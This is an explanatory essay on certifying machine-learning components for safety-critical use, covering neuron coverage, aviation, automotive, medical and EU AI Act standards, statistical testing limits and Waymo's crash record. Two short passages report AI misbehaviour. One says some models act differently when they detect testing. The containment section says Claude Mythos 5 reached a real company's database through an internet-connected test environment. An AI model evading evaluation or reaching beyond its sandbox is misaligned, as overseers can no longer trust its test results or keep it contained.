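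*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that tracing fails because requirements specify neither the training process nor the weights. That seems right. The paper also attributes the failure to a lack of determinism, which is less convincing because the pedestrian detector is as deterministic as the bank's loan classifier.

Dmitriev and colleagues avoid the problem for Level D software, whose failure would have only minor effects. They treat the trained network as the low-level requirements, written in arithmetic instead of words. This works only because Level D does not require developers to trace low-level requirements or measure code coverage, so they can satisfy every objective with ordinary tests of the high-level requirements.

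*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes an attempt to meet Level C with a network that reads airport signs. The project found no relevant way to measure how well tests covered the network's low-level requirements, and it left out coverage of the network's code because the measure would not be representative. It relied on two dissimilar networks to make up for the weaker evidence about each. This approach is familiar in aviation, but it helps less if both networks make the same mistake.

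### Counting neurons instead of lines

Researchers have tried to adapt structural coverage to reflect the weights. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. Ten random inputs ran 100% of the code in each of their 15 networks but activated between 0.3% and about 33% of the neurons.

In the pedestrian detector, the adult and the dog activate only the first neuron, so neuron coverage is 50% with a threshold of zero. Activating the second neuron requires a faster object. An adult sprinting at 5 metres per second scores −1.4, so the network misses a real pedestrian and the test exposes a fault. A car would also activate the second neuron, but the network correctly rejects it. Either test raises coverage to 100%, but neither reveals that the network misses children.

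Pei and colleagues' program altered images to activate more neurons and to make similar networks disagree, and it found thousands of mistakes. In one, a driving network steered correctly in a photograph of a road but turned towards the guardrail in a slightly darker version. It is less clear how much neuron coverage contributed. In one comparison, the program found 776 disagreements when it tried to raise neuron coverage and 871 when it did not, although the 776 were more varied. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the search for inputs that fool a network, rather than high coverage, probably finds the faults.

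The most direct test of whether higher neuron coverage exposes more mistakes found little support for the idea. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks, using a method designed to increase neuron coverage. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive relationship between coverage and the number of mistakes exposed, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less realistic. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) also concluded that coverage measures are a poor guide to how many faults a set of tests will find.

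Testing driven by neuron coverage may still lead testers to some problems that other methods miss. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that such testing finds fewer defects than searching directly for inputs that fool the network. But retraining the network on the results of the direct search did not repair the defects that coverage had helped to find.

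Newer measures are more complicated but not obviously better. One of them, Neural Coverage, measures how widely neurons' outputs vary across the tests. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that the score can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. The measure's inventors had suggested ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score for one network was about 10% below the highest. The measure also has no maximum, so a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

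Ordinary code coverage, like neuron coverage, is not a very good guide to faults, as Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge, but finding faults is only part of what code coverage does in aviation. If no test reaches a line of spoiler code, an engineer can read the line and decide whether it needs a test, a requirement or deletion. A neuron that no test activates is harder to review because the engineer usually cannot tell what it is for, and deleting it may change the network's behaviour elsewhere.

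### Factories, cars and medical devices

Other industries have similar rules. IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, meaning safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly, such as the emergency shutdown system at a chemical plant. It has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest.

Under IEC 61508, engineers calculate how often hardware will fail at random. They cannot do the same for a mistake in a design or program, which is there from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* that the standard therefore aims to keep the effect of such mistakes negligible for the required safety integrity level by restricting working methods and tools. Its tables grade each technique from mandatory to "not recommended". For example, breaking requirements into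 a hierarchy is highly recommended at every level.

According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the 2010 edition does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and takes no position at SIL 1. "Not recommended" is strong advice, but a developer can still use the technique and justify it. The entry is also narrower than this summary implies. It covers only AI used to correct faults, and it dates from before deep neural networks were common. A better reason for caution is Ladkin's point that the standard's techniques do not work on software whose internal structure nobody can analyse.

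Europe's railway software standard, EN 50716, has the same difficulty. A draft amendment from April 2026, published in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, explains that engineers using machine learning do not break system requirements down into parts they can trace to the software. It adds that they cannot know how much of the trained software their tests cover, because they cannot see or analyse its structure. The draft offers guidance but leaves the technical requirements unchanged.

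ISO 26262, the standard for cars, has four levels, A to D. Engineers choose one by asking how severe an injury could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could prevent the harm. As in aviation, they trace requirements into code, and the standard recommends MC/DC most strongly at the highest level. But ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronic systems. When the pedestrian detector misses a child, arguably nothing has malfunctioned, because the miss is what Turing called an error of conclusion. The car industry has since written a separate standard for this kind of failure.

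IEC 62304, a standard for medical software, sorts software into three classes by how badly a failure could injure someone. It requires developers to trace between requirements, tests and risk control measures, but does not set a structural coverage target. In the highest class, developers must also write a detailed design for each unit of the software. For a neural network, they can describe the layers and the training, but a reviewer could not learn from that description for which patients the network's output will be wrong.

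Developers can also separate risky parts of medical software from the rest. LDRA's *How software segregation minimizes the impact of AI/ML on safety-critical software* recommends doing this with AI and checking its output before other software uses it. In an insulin pump, for example, a learned system could suggest a dose while a few lines of hand-written code reject anything above a safe maximum. This works well when a simple rule can prevent the worst harm. It would not help the pedestrian detector much, because no simple rule can detect when the network has missed a child.

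### Did these standards ever prove that software was safe?

Defenders of the existing standards point out that the standards were never offered as proof. A developer who satisfies all 71 objectives at Level A has shown that the development was careful, but has not measured how often the software will fail. DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate. Hayhurst and colleagues quoted a textbook's remark that "'Enough' implies judgement" and wrote that nobody had managed to define an objective test measure of software quality.

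The people who revised the aviation standard relied on that kind of judgement. According to *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012), they thought DO-178B already struck the right balance between developers' effort and the resulting confidence, so they aimed to update it "without raising the bar". They could cite many years of safe flying, but no calculation showing that 71 objectives were enough and 60 were too few.

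Careful development also does not guarantee that the requirements are right. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty data from a single sensor. The software worked as Boeing had specified. A reviewer could have traced every line of code to a requirement and still missed the problem, unless they also questioned the requirement.

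It would be unfair to demand a proof of safety from learned systems when nobody demands one from hand-written software. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) reasonably argues that AI developers cannot follow conventional good practice and will need other arguments for their systems' safety.

But the old standards were based on experience with code that people had written and could read. Over decades, engineers learned that a team that traces its requirements and tests every decision usually produces dependable software. They have no comparable experience with neural networks. The spoiler software and the pedestrian detector both reach 100% MC/DC, but an engineer can read the spoilers' one line of logic and see when they will extend, while the detector's code is the same whether or not it can detect a child.

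## What have standards bodies put in place for learned components?

Because reviewers cannot judge a neural network from its code, standards bodies have mostly focused on what people still decide when they build a learned system, such as the conditions it must work in, the data it learns from and the conventional parts around it. Much of this work is in draft, and even the finished documents leave many of the hardest decisions to the developer.

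### Data requirements for a runway detector

EASA's approach for aircraft, called "learning assurance", moves much of the checking from the code to the data. Developers have to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs as required on inputs that were not in its training data.

Engineers usually draw development as a V. They work down one side from the requirements to the code, then up the other, testing the parts and then the whole. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data and the training, which makes a W. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) traces this W-shaped process to an earlier joint project between the two. Daedalean, a Swiss company, was then developing a camera system to guide landings.

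For example, a manufacturer building a network to find the runway in a camera image would first define the operating domain, the conditions in which the whole system must work, such as paved runways in daylight from three kilometres away. Its engineers would then define a more detailed domain for the network itself, which can include the brightness and contrast of the image and any blur from vibration. EASA explains that the network's domain can be narrower than the system's. If the network does badly in heavy rain, the manufacturer can exclude heavy rain from the network's domain, but the system then has to detect when conditions are outside that domain.

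The next step is to write requirements for the data, covering where the images came from, how accurate they are, how people labelled them, and how independent the test images are from the training images. The hardest requirement to meet is that the data be complete and representative. If the engineers divide each of six conditions, such as the height of the sun and the width of the runway, into four ranges, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, and twenty images of each would total 81,920.

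A reviewer can see that images of a narrow, wet runway under a low sun are missing, much as a reviewer of ordinary software can see that a requirement is missing. A requirement for images of people under 1.5 metres tall could have exposed the pedestrian detector's blind spot before anyone trained it. But this works only for conditions that somebody has listed. For example, the manufacturer could fill all 4,096 combinations without including any images of the large crosses that airports paint on closed runways.

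During training, the developers record which data and training run produced each version of the model. Bezzecchi and colleagues say this record helps engineers and auditors find the causes of odd results. It links a model to its origins more loosely than older records linked a line of code to a requirement, because it shows where the weights came from but not what any of them does.

The engineers then test the trained model on independent images, including slightly disturbed ones. EASA also wants a numerical limit on how much worse the model could do on new inputs. If the network misses the runway in 40 of 10,000 test images, a simple statistical formula puts the true miss rate, with 95% confidence, at no more than:

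0.4% + √(ln 20 / (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 1.6%

Tighter formulas exist, but they also normally assume that the test images are a random sample of the conditions in which the aircraft will land. If the manufacturer took most of its photographs at dry airports near its factory, the result could be badly wrong even if it was calculated correctly.

Finally, the engineers move the network to the aircraft's computer, which may use less precise arithmetic. A runway that scored 0.503 on the training computer might score 0.498 on the aircraft and fall below a threshold of 0.5. The manufacturer has to document this conversion and show that it does not make the model worse. The usual rules on tracing and code coverage still apply to the software that runs the network, but the engineers must also compare the installed model with the trained one.

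### Should regulators check the process or the model?

The aviation industry wants a standard for this work that American and European regulators would both accept, as they accept DO-178C for ordinary software. In 2019, SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set up a joint committee to write one. The standard will be called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe.

According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the standard's first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It will go no higher than Level C, so nobody could use it for a network whose failure might be hazardous or catastrophic. The committee received about 1,800 comments in a ballot that ended in April 2025, and at the time aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard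 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December, and expected a document of worked use cases in June 2027.

The same EUROCAE page describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is odd because the committee's first edition covers only frozen models.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report a different objection from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which says the draft concentrates on how developers build a model instead of on evaluating the model they install. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the finished model and supply evidence that it meets each one. The requirements would cover how closely the model's outputs match the right answers, how large an error to expect in use, how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and how it behaves outside its intended domain.

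The FAA has a good case, because learning assurance has no track record like DO-178C's. But measurements are not enough on their own, since engineers who forgot the painted crosses when they collected training images will probably forget them in the test images too. The two sides may also disagree less than it seems. The committee's own slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

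The FAA has already agreed with one manufacturer, Collins Aerospace, on how to show that a neural network meets the existing rules. The network suggests the best cruising altitude to the pilot, who makes the decision, and a failure would have only minor effects. Because the network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, engineers can presumably use that algorithm to calculate the right answer for any number of flights. They cannot do this for photographs of runways, which a person has to label. The agreement is a useful precedent for simple advisory tools, but it covers only the evidence Collins needs and does not approve every aircraft that might carry the network.

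EASA will at first accept only Level C and below, and it will not relax the rules for a network just because the network is a small part of a larger system. Bezzecchi and colleagues (2025) expected the agency's first formal approvals by the end of that year. EASA (2026) listed guidance, research and proposed rules, but no approved product, in a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators.

EASA published its proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It describes them as detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that the agency had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

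Until the rules are final, manufacturers have to agree terms with EASA case by case. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that the agency gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about an aircraft's operation into evidence about the learning. So the manufacturer of the runway detector still has to decide how many photographs of wet runways are enough and persuade EASA to agree. EASA has funded research on measuring whether data is representative, which may eventually shorten these discussions.

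### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 is little help when a pedestrian detector misses a child, so the car industry wrote ISO 21448, published in 2022, for such cases. It deals with hazards from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, and with foreseeable misuse by drivers.

The problem is older than neural networks. An engineer might program cruise control to ignore stationary objects so that the car does not brake for every road sign. A car that works as specified will then also ignore a stationary lorry.

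Under ISO 21448, engineers look for "triggering conditions", such as a low sun or a person carrying a wardrobe, that could expose a weakness and lead to harm. They sort driving situations by whether they know about them and whether the car handles them safely. If they find that a car's pedestrian detector misses people under 1.5 metres tall, they can retrain it, add another sensor or restrict where the car drives itself. Dangerous situations that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with, because engineers have to search for them with analysis, simulation and test drives until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

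Some of these situations are ordinary, like the pedestrian crossing away from a marked crossing in the Uber crash in Tempe. A team following ISO 21448 would have been expected to check whether the car could handle such a pedestrian. Under the standard, each manufacturer sets its own level of acceptable risk, such as being as safe as a careful human driver, and must justify both that target and its evidence for meeting it.

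In December 2024, ISO added ISO/PAS 8800, a document specifically about AI in cars. SGS's *Introducing ISO/PAS 8800* (2025) presents it as a companion to the other two. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), it applies to safety-related systems in mass-produced vehicles other than mopeds, and covers the risk that an AI system's output is not good enough.

ISO/PAS 8800 describes properties of an AI system that a manufacturer can use to argue that a car poses no unreasonable risk. It focuses on machine learning but, as ISO acknowledges, does not cover particular methods such as deep neural networks in detail. This is a large omission because cars with cameras usually depend on deep networks to recognise what is in front of them. The document is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue before experts have agreed on a full standard. ISO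 moved it to the revision stage in February 2026, only 14 months after publishing it.

The Chinese carmaker Geely received the first ISO/PAS 8800 certificate in 2025, according to *First global ISO/PAS 8800:2024 AI safety certification awarded to Geely* (Awan, 2025). The certificate covers Geely's process for developing safe AI, not any of its cars. Neither ISO document gives a manufacturer permission to sell a vehicle; that permission depends on separate national and international rules.

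### A simple part that limits a learned one

Engineers can sometimes avoid having to understand a network by limiting what it can do. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, covers this approach, in which a conventional safety function protects people from equipment that AI controls. It also covers AI inside a safety function and AI as a tool for designing one.

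Consider a warehouse vehicle that a neural network steers at up to 2 metres per second. A laser scanner measures the distance to anything ahead, and a short hand-written program applies the brakes if an object is too close. The vehicle needs this much room to stop:

stopping distance = (speed × reaction time) + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow the vehicle by 2 metres per second every second, it needs 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 metres to stop. An engineer can trace the rule to a requirement, test every branch of the code and measure the brakes. As long as the scanner and brakes work, the vehicle will not run into a shelf that the scanner can detect, whatever the learned component's weights are.

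People move, so the limit has to be larger. Someone walking towards the vehicle at 1.6 metres per second covers about 1.9 metres in the 1.2 seconds it takes to stop. The engineers would need a limit of about 3.3 metres, which might make the vehicle stop constantly in a busy aisle. They could lower its speed instead, but the company bought it to move things quickly.

The old premise still holds for the braking program, because a person wrote the rule and another person can read it. But the program protects only against dangers the rule covers. A scanner mounted at ankle height, for example, would miss a load hanging from a forklift. The arrangement also needs a safe state. A warehouse vehicle can usually stop, but an aircraft has to hand control to something else that can fly it.

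TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives advice but sets no requirements for products. It sorts AI technology into three classes: what existing safety standards can handle, what needs additional methods, and what no known method can make safe enough. Engineers still have to judge which class a particular network belongs to.

Its successor, TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC's proposal for the new document keeps conventional safety functions as one of the main subjects. The examples will matter a great deal to engineers deciding how much protection is enough, but the part containing them, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

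### Changes agreed in advance

The draft aviation standard requires models to stop learning before they enter service. Makers of medical software, however, often want to retrain their models as they collect more data, and in the United States a significant change to an authorised device normally needs a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A predetermined change control plan lets a company ask for permission in advance. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the FDA reviews the plan as part of the original application, and that the company can then make the changes the plan covers without applying again.

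According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a company's plan must specify the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have. The FDA published its final guidance in December 2024. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

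A company that sells software for detecting eye disease might write a plan for retraining its model to support two new cameras. This is a realistic reason to retrain, because D'Amour and colleagues found that such models could vary in quality on an unfamiliar camera. The plan could require 2,000 new training photographs and several hundred test photographs from each camera. The new version would have to detect at least 90% of diseased eyes and correctly clear at least 85% of healthy ones. The company would also test it on photographs from the old camera, because retraining could make the model worse on those. If the new version failed, the company would keep using the old version.

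The size of the test matters as much as the threshold. If the test includes only 100 diseased eyes, a model whose true detection rate is 85% has about a one-in-ten chance of reaching a 90% threshold by luck. A company that retrains every month and releases any version that passes would probably release a substandard one within a year or so. The FDA therefore has to consider the number of patients and the number of attempts as well as the threshold.

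In February 2020, for example, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that guides a nurse or other non-specialist in moving an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The authorisation included a plan for future changes to the software, almost three years before Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve such plans.

Of these schemes, the change control plan most resembles a traditional requirement. Someone writes down in advance how well the next version must perform, and a reviewer can check the results against it. But the check covers only what the plan measures. Two versions of the eye software could both pass and still disagree about patients with a rare condition that appears in none of the test photographs. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* stresses that the exemption applies only to changes the plan covers, so the company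 could not use its camera plan to start diagnosing a different disease.

### The EU AI Act and its late standards

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for systems that keep learning. A change does not trigger a new assessment if the developer described it in advance and included it in the first assessment. The Act covers far more than medical devices. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk uses that include credit scoring, sorting job applications, marking exams and controlling the safety of critical infrastructure.

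If the bank with the loan classifier operated in the EU, it would therefore have to identify foreseeable risks and manage them for as long as it used the system. Its data would have to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The classifier would have to be appropriately accurate and able to handle errors and unusual inputs, and the developer would have to state its accuracy in the instructions. The Act also requires logs, technical documents and human oversight.

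The developer must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these requirements, before selling the system or putting it into service. For credit scoring, the developer does this itself. For some products, including many medical devices, an outside body must take part.

The Act does not specify how accurate a system must be. A bank cannot tell from the text whether a classifier that wrongly refuses three in every hundred reliable borrowers is appropriate. Legislators left most of that detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company does not have to follow them, but if it does, regulators presume that it meets the duties those standards cover.

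The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed the deadline. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement of other parts of the Act, including new transparency rules, began on 2 August 2026 as planned.

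So no bank has yet had to put a loan classifier through this assessment. The delay is understandable, because it would be hard to punish a company for missing an "appropriate" level when nobody has explained how to measure it. But borrowers whom a classifier wrongly refuses will wait 16 months longer for the protection, and the standards bodies now have less reason to hurry.

The arrangement also gives a lot of power to the people who write the standards, many of whom work for companies that will have to follow them. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request is reasonable, because a committee that decides how to measure whether a loan classifier is accurate enough is in effect deciding how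 many people a bank may wrongly refuse.

Aviation depends on unfinished standards too. The Act leaves the detailed rules for aircraft to EASA, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency worries ED-324 may arrive too late to support those rules.

### Do any of these reach general-purpose models?

These documents offer little help to an airline that wants to put a chatbot's language model in the cockpit. The first edition of ED-324 covers only learning from labelled examples, whereas language models learn mostly by predicting text, and often by reinforcement learning afterwards. NPA 2025-07 also covers unsupervised learning but leaves generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed guidance that adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no person present. Developers can comment on this guidance, but it is not yet a rule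 they can certify against.

The methods would be difficult to extend even if the scope were wider. The engineers who built the runway detector could divide its conditions into 4,096 combinations, but nobody can list all the conditions for a model that accepts any text. ISO 21448 and the FDA's plans have the same difficulty, because both start from a stated use. A company could still freeze the model and test it for only one narrow task. It would also need the model's supplier to promise not to replace the model without warning, since the test results would apply only to the version tested.

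Containment is more promising. The draft scope of TS 22440 includes all types of AI unless it states otherwise, and a conventional program can limit an agent just as it can limit a warehouse vehicle. For instance, a few lines of code could block every internet connection except those on a short list. Engineers can check such a barrier with the methods they already use for ordinary software, but they do have to check it. Claude Mythos 5, for example, reached a real company's database because somebody had left its test environment connected to the internet.

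The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the Digital Omnibus did not postpone them. Developers must supply technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. For the most powerful models, they must also test for serious risks to society, reduce those risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can meet all of these duties without writing down what the model should do in any particular situation.

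## Can enough testing make up for code that does not reveal the behaviour?

An engineer who cannot tell from a network's code how it will behave can still run the network and count its mistakes. This works equally well for hand-written and learned software, because the engineer does not need to know why the system behaves as it does. But serious failures need to be very rare, and showing that they are takes a great deal of testing.

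### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a carmaker wants to show that its pedestrian detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. It tests the detector on n independently chosen pedestrians, and the detector finds them all. The chance that a detector with a true miss rate of p would pass this test is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The carmaker can claim 95% confidence if a detector that misses one in 1,000 would have had no more than a 5% chance of passing. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives:

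n = ln 20 / p ≈ 3 / p

So the carmaker needs to test the detector on about 3,000 pedestrians without a single miss, which is quite manageable. The 95% means that the test would wrongly pass a detector that bad about one time in 20, not that this detector has a 95% chance of being good enough.

The usual target for a critical aircraft system is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the same formula, the manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of flying by one aircraft, which is not feasible. The strict target is still reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a system that just meets it has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

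Cars fall in between. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used 2013 figures to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as American drivers.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a failure to show a rate no worse | Miles to show a rate 20% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
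| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, the 11-billion-mile figure for deaths would rise to 215 billion. A company can therefore learn a lot about injuries long before it can show much about deaths.

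### Why engineers went back to reading the code

Butler and Finelli of NASA looked for ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and found none that worked. Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, engineers running 10,000 copies would still wait 114 years, on average, to see one failure.

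Engineers could also keep fixing faults and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to about 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear.

A manufacturer could also ask separate teams to write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too.

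The committee that wrote the aviation software standard considered setting numerical limits on software errors but, according to Littlewood and Strigini, decided that no existing way of estimating them was trustworthy enough. Instead, it specified how developers should work, with more objectives to meet at higher integrity levels. British regulators certified the Airbus A320, which depends on software to fly, although *Design for validation* quotes their head of avionics admitting that they could not fully verify the software.

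Code review was attractive because it can cover cases that nobody has tested. If a line of code extends the spoilers whenever the pilot pulls the lever, a reviewer who reads it learns something about every flight on which it runs, while a test pilot who pulls the lever learns about one flight. Engineers lose this advantage when they replace that line with a neural network.

Littlewood and Strigini did not think code review had solved the problem. They thought regulators demanded a very low failure rate and then, because nobody could demonstrate it, accepted "some other, insufficient method of certification". In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complained that people had used their argument to defend existing practice, and that there was still little hard evidence of how well the recommended methods worked. Their complaint is fair, because being unable to get one kind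 of evidence does not make another kind sufficient.

They preferred to design systems so that no single program had to be so reliable. Under British nuclear guidance, for example, engineers could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a reactor needed other protection as well. Measurement can work when the required reliability is lower. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers who can measure a program's reliability but only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk.

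### What the formula takes for granted

The 3/p formula is valid only if the tests resemble real use, the trials are independent and the system stays the same. None of these conditions is guaranteed for ordinary software, and all three are harder to defend for learned systems.

If the carmaker photographed its 3,000 pedestrians in summer, the result supports a claim only about summer. An engineer might read a hand-written program and see that the season makes no difference, but could not easily rule out that a network has learned to identify pedestrians by their bare arms. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so their results may not predict how they behave in real use, even if the test closely copies real conditions.

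Testers can easily overestimate how independent their test cases are. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second during a two-minute landing approach produces 3,600 images, but they all show one runway in one afternoon's light. A network that misses the runway in one image will probably miss it in many others, so these images are weaker evidence than 3,600 independent ones, which could be enough to show that the network misses the runway less than once in 1,000 images. Simulation can produce far more variety, but only of the kinds its designers thought of. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests practical, but that engineers then had to ask whether the simulator and the program that marked the answers were right.

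Updates cause the most trouble in practice. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that engineers can be confident in a fix only after a long run without failures. Someone who changes a hand-written program can compare the two versions to see which parts to test again. Retraining may change every weight in a network, and a comparison would show only that billions of numbers are different. The home robot, for example, was running its old weights during its eight safe months on the stairs.

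Strictly, the count therefore restarts with every new set of weights. A company may be able to count some of the earlier testing by showing that both versions behave alike, for example by running them on the same recorded journeys, but it has to justify doing so. A system that keeps learning in use is even harder to test because its failure rate may keep changing, and Butler and Finelli point out that a changing rate takes more testing to measure than a constant one.

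### Waymo's 271 million miles

The strongest argument for testing comes from driverless taxis. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its cars' crashes, whoever was at fault, with an estimate of how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

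| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Anyone reported injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Serious crashes are so rare that the first row depends on a small count. Waymo reports 55 fewer than expected, which implies about three where human drivers would have had 58. For a count of three, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. Even 8.8 would be 85% below the human figure, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

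The method comes from a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Waymo takes the human figures from police reports in the same areas, excludes motorways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

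Researchers outside the company have reached a similar result with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of driverless crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, but other vehicles ran into the back of them only 40% less often, which is what one would expect if the cars drive well but can do little about the drivers behind them.

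The choice of benchmark still makes a big difference in some cities. The institute found the smallest improvement in San Francisco, where the crash rate was 35% lower, compared with 76% lower in Phoenix, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Waymo's own injury figures, San Francisco has the largest improvement, at 90%. The two studies count different crashes, so both may be right, but a ranking of cities deserves little weight.

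Comparing self-driving cars with the average human driver could also be unfair, because the average driver has an older car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that also compared Waymo with people driving recent models with modern safety aids. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than the drivers of these newer cars.

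Together these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people than human drivers would have on the same streets. Nobody had to interpret the cars' neural networks to gather this evidence. A car can evidently be much safer than a human driver even though no engineer can explain what most of the weights in its neural network do.

The record is much less informative about deaths. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crash, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. After one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million. Many versions of the software also contributed to the total. Waymo drove more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a single version would need about a year and a half to reach 275 million, and the company would almost certainly replace it before then.

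The record also cannot show much about rare or new situations. If some unusual road layout comes up once in 50 million miles and the car crashes every time, the total would include about five such crashes and still look excellent. There were nine head-on collisions in which an airbag deployed, against 13 expected, but that difference is too small to mean anything. Analysts also object that the cars travel only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Because the cars share their software, one unfamiliar event can affect many of them at once. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in streets across the city, a kind of failure that crash statistics hardly capture.

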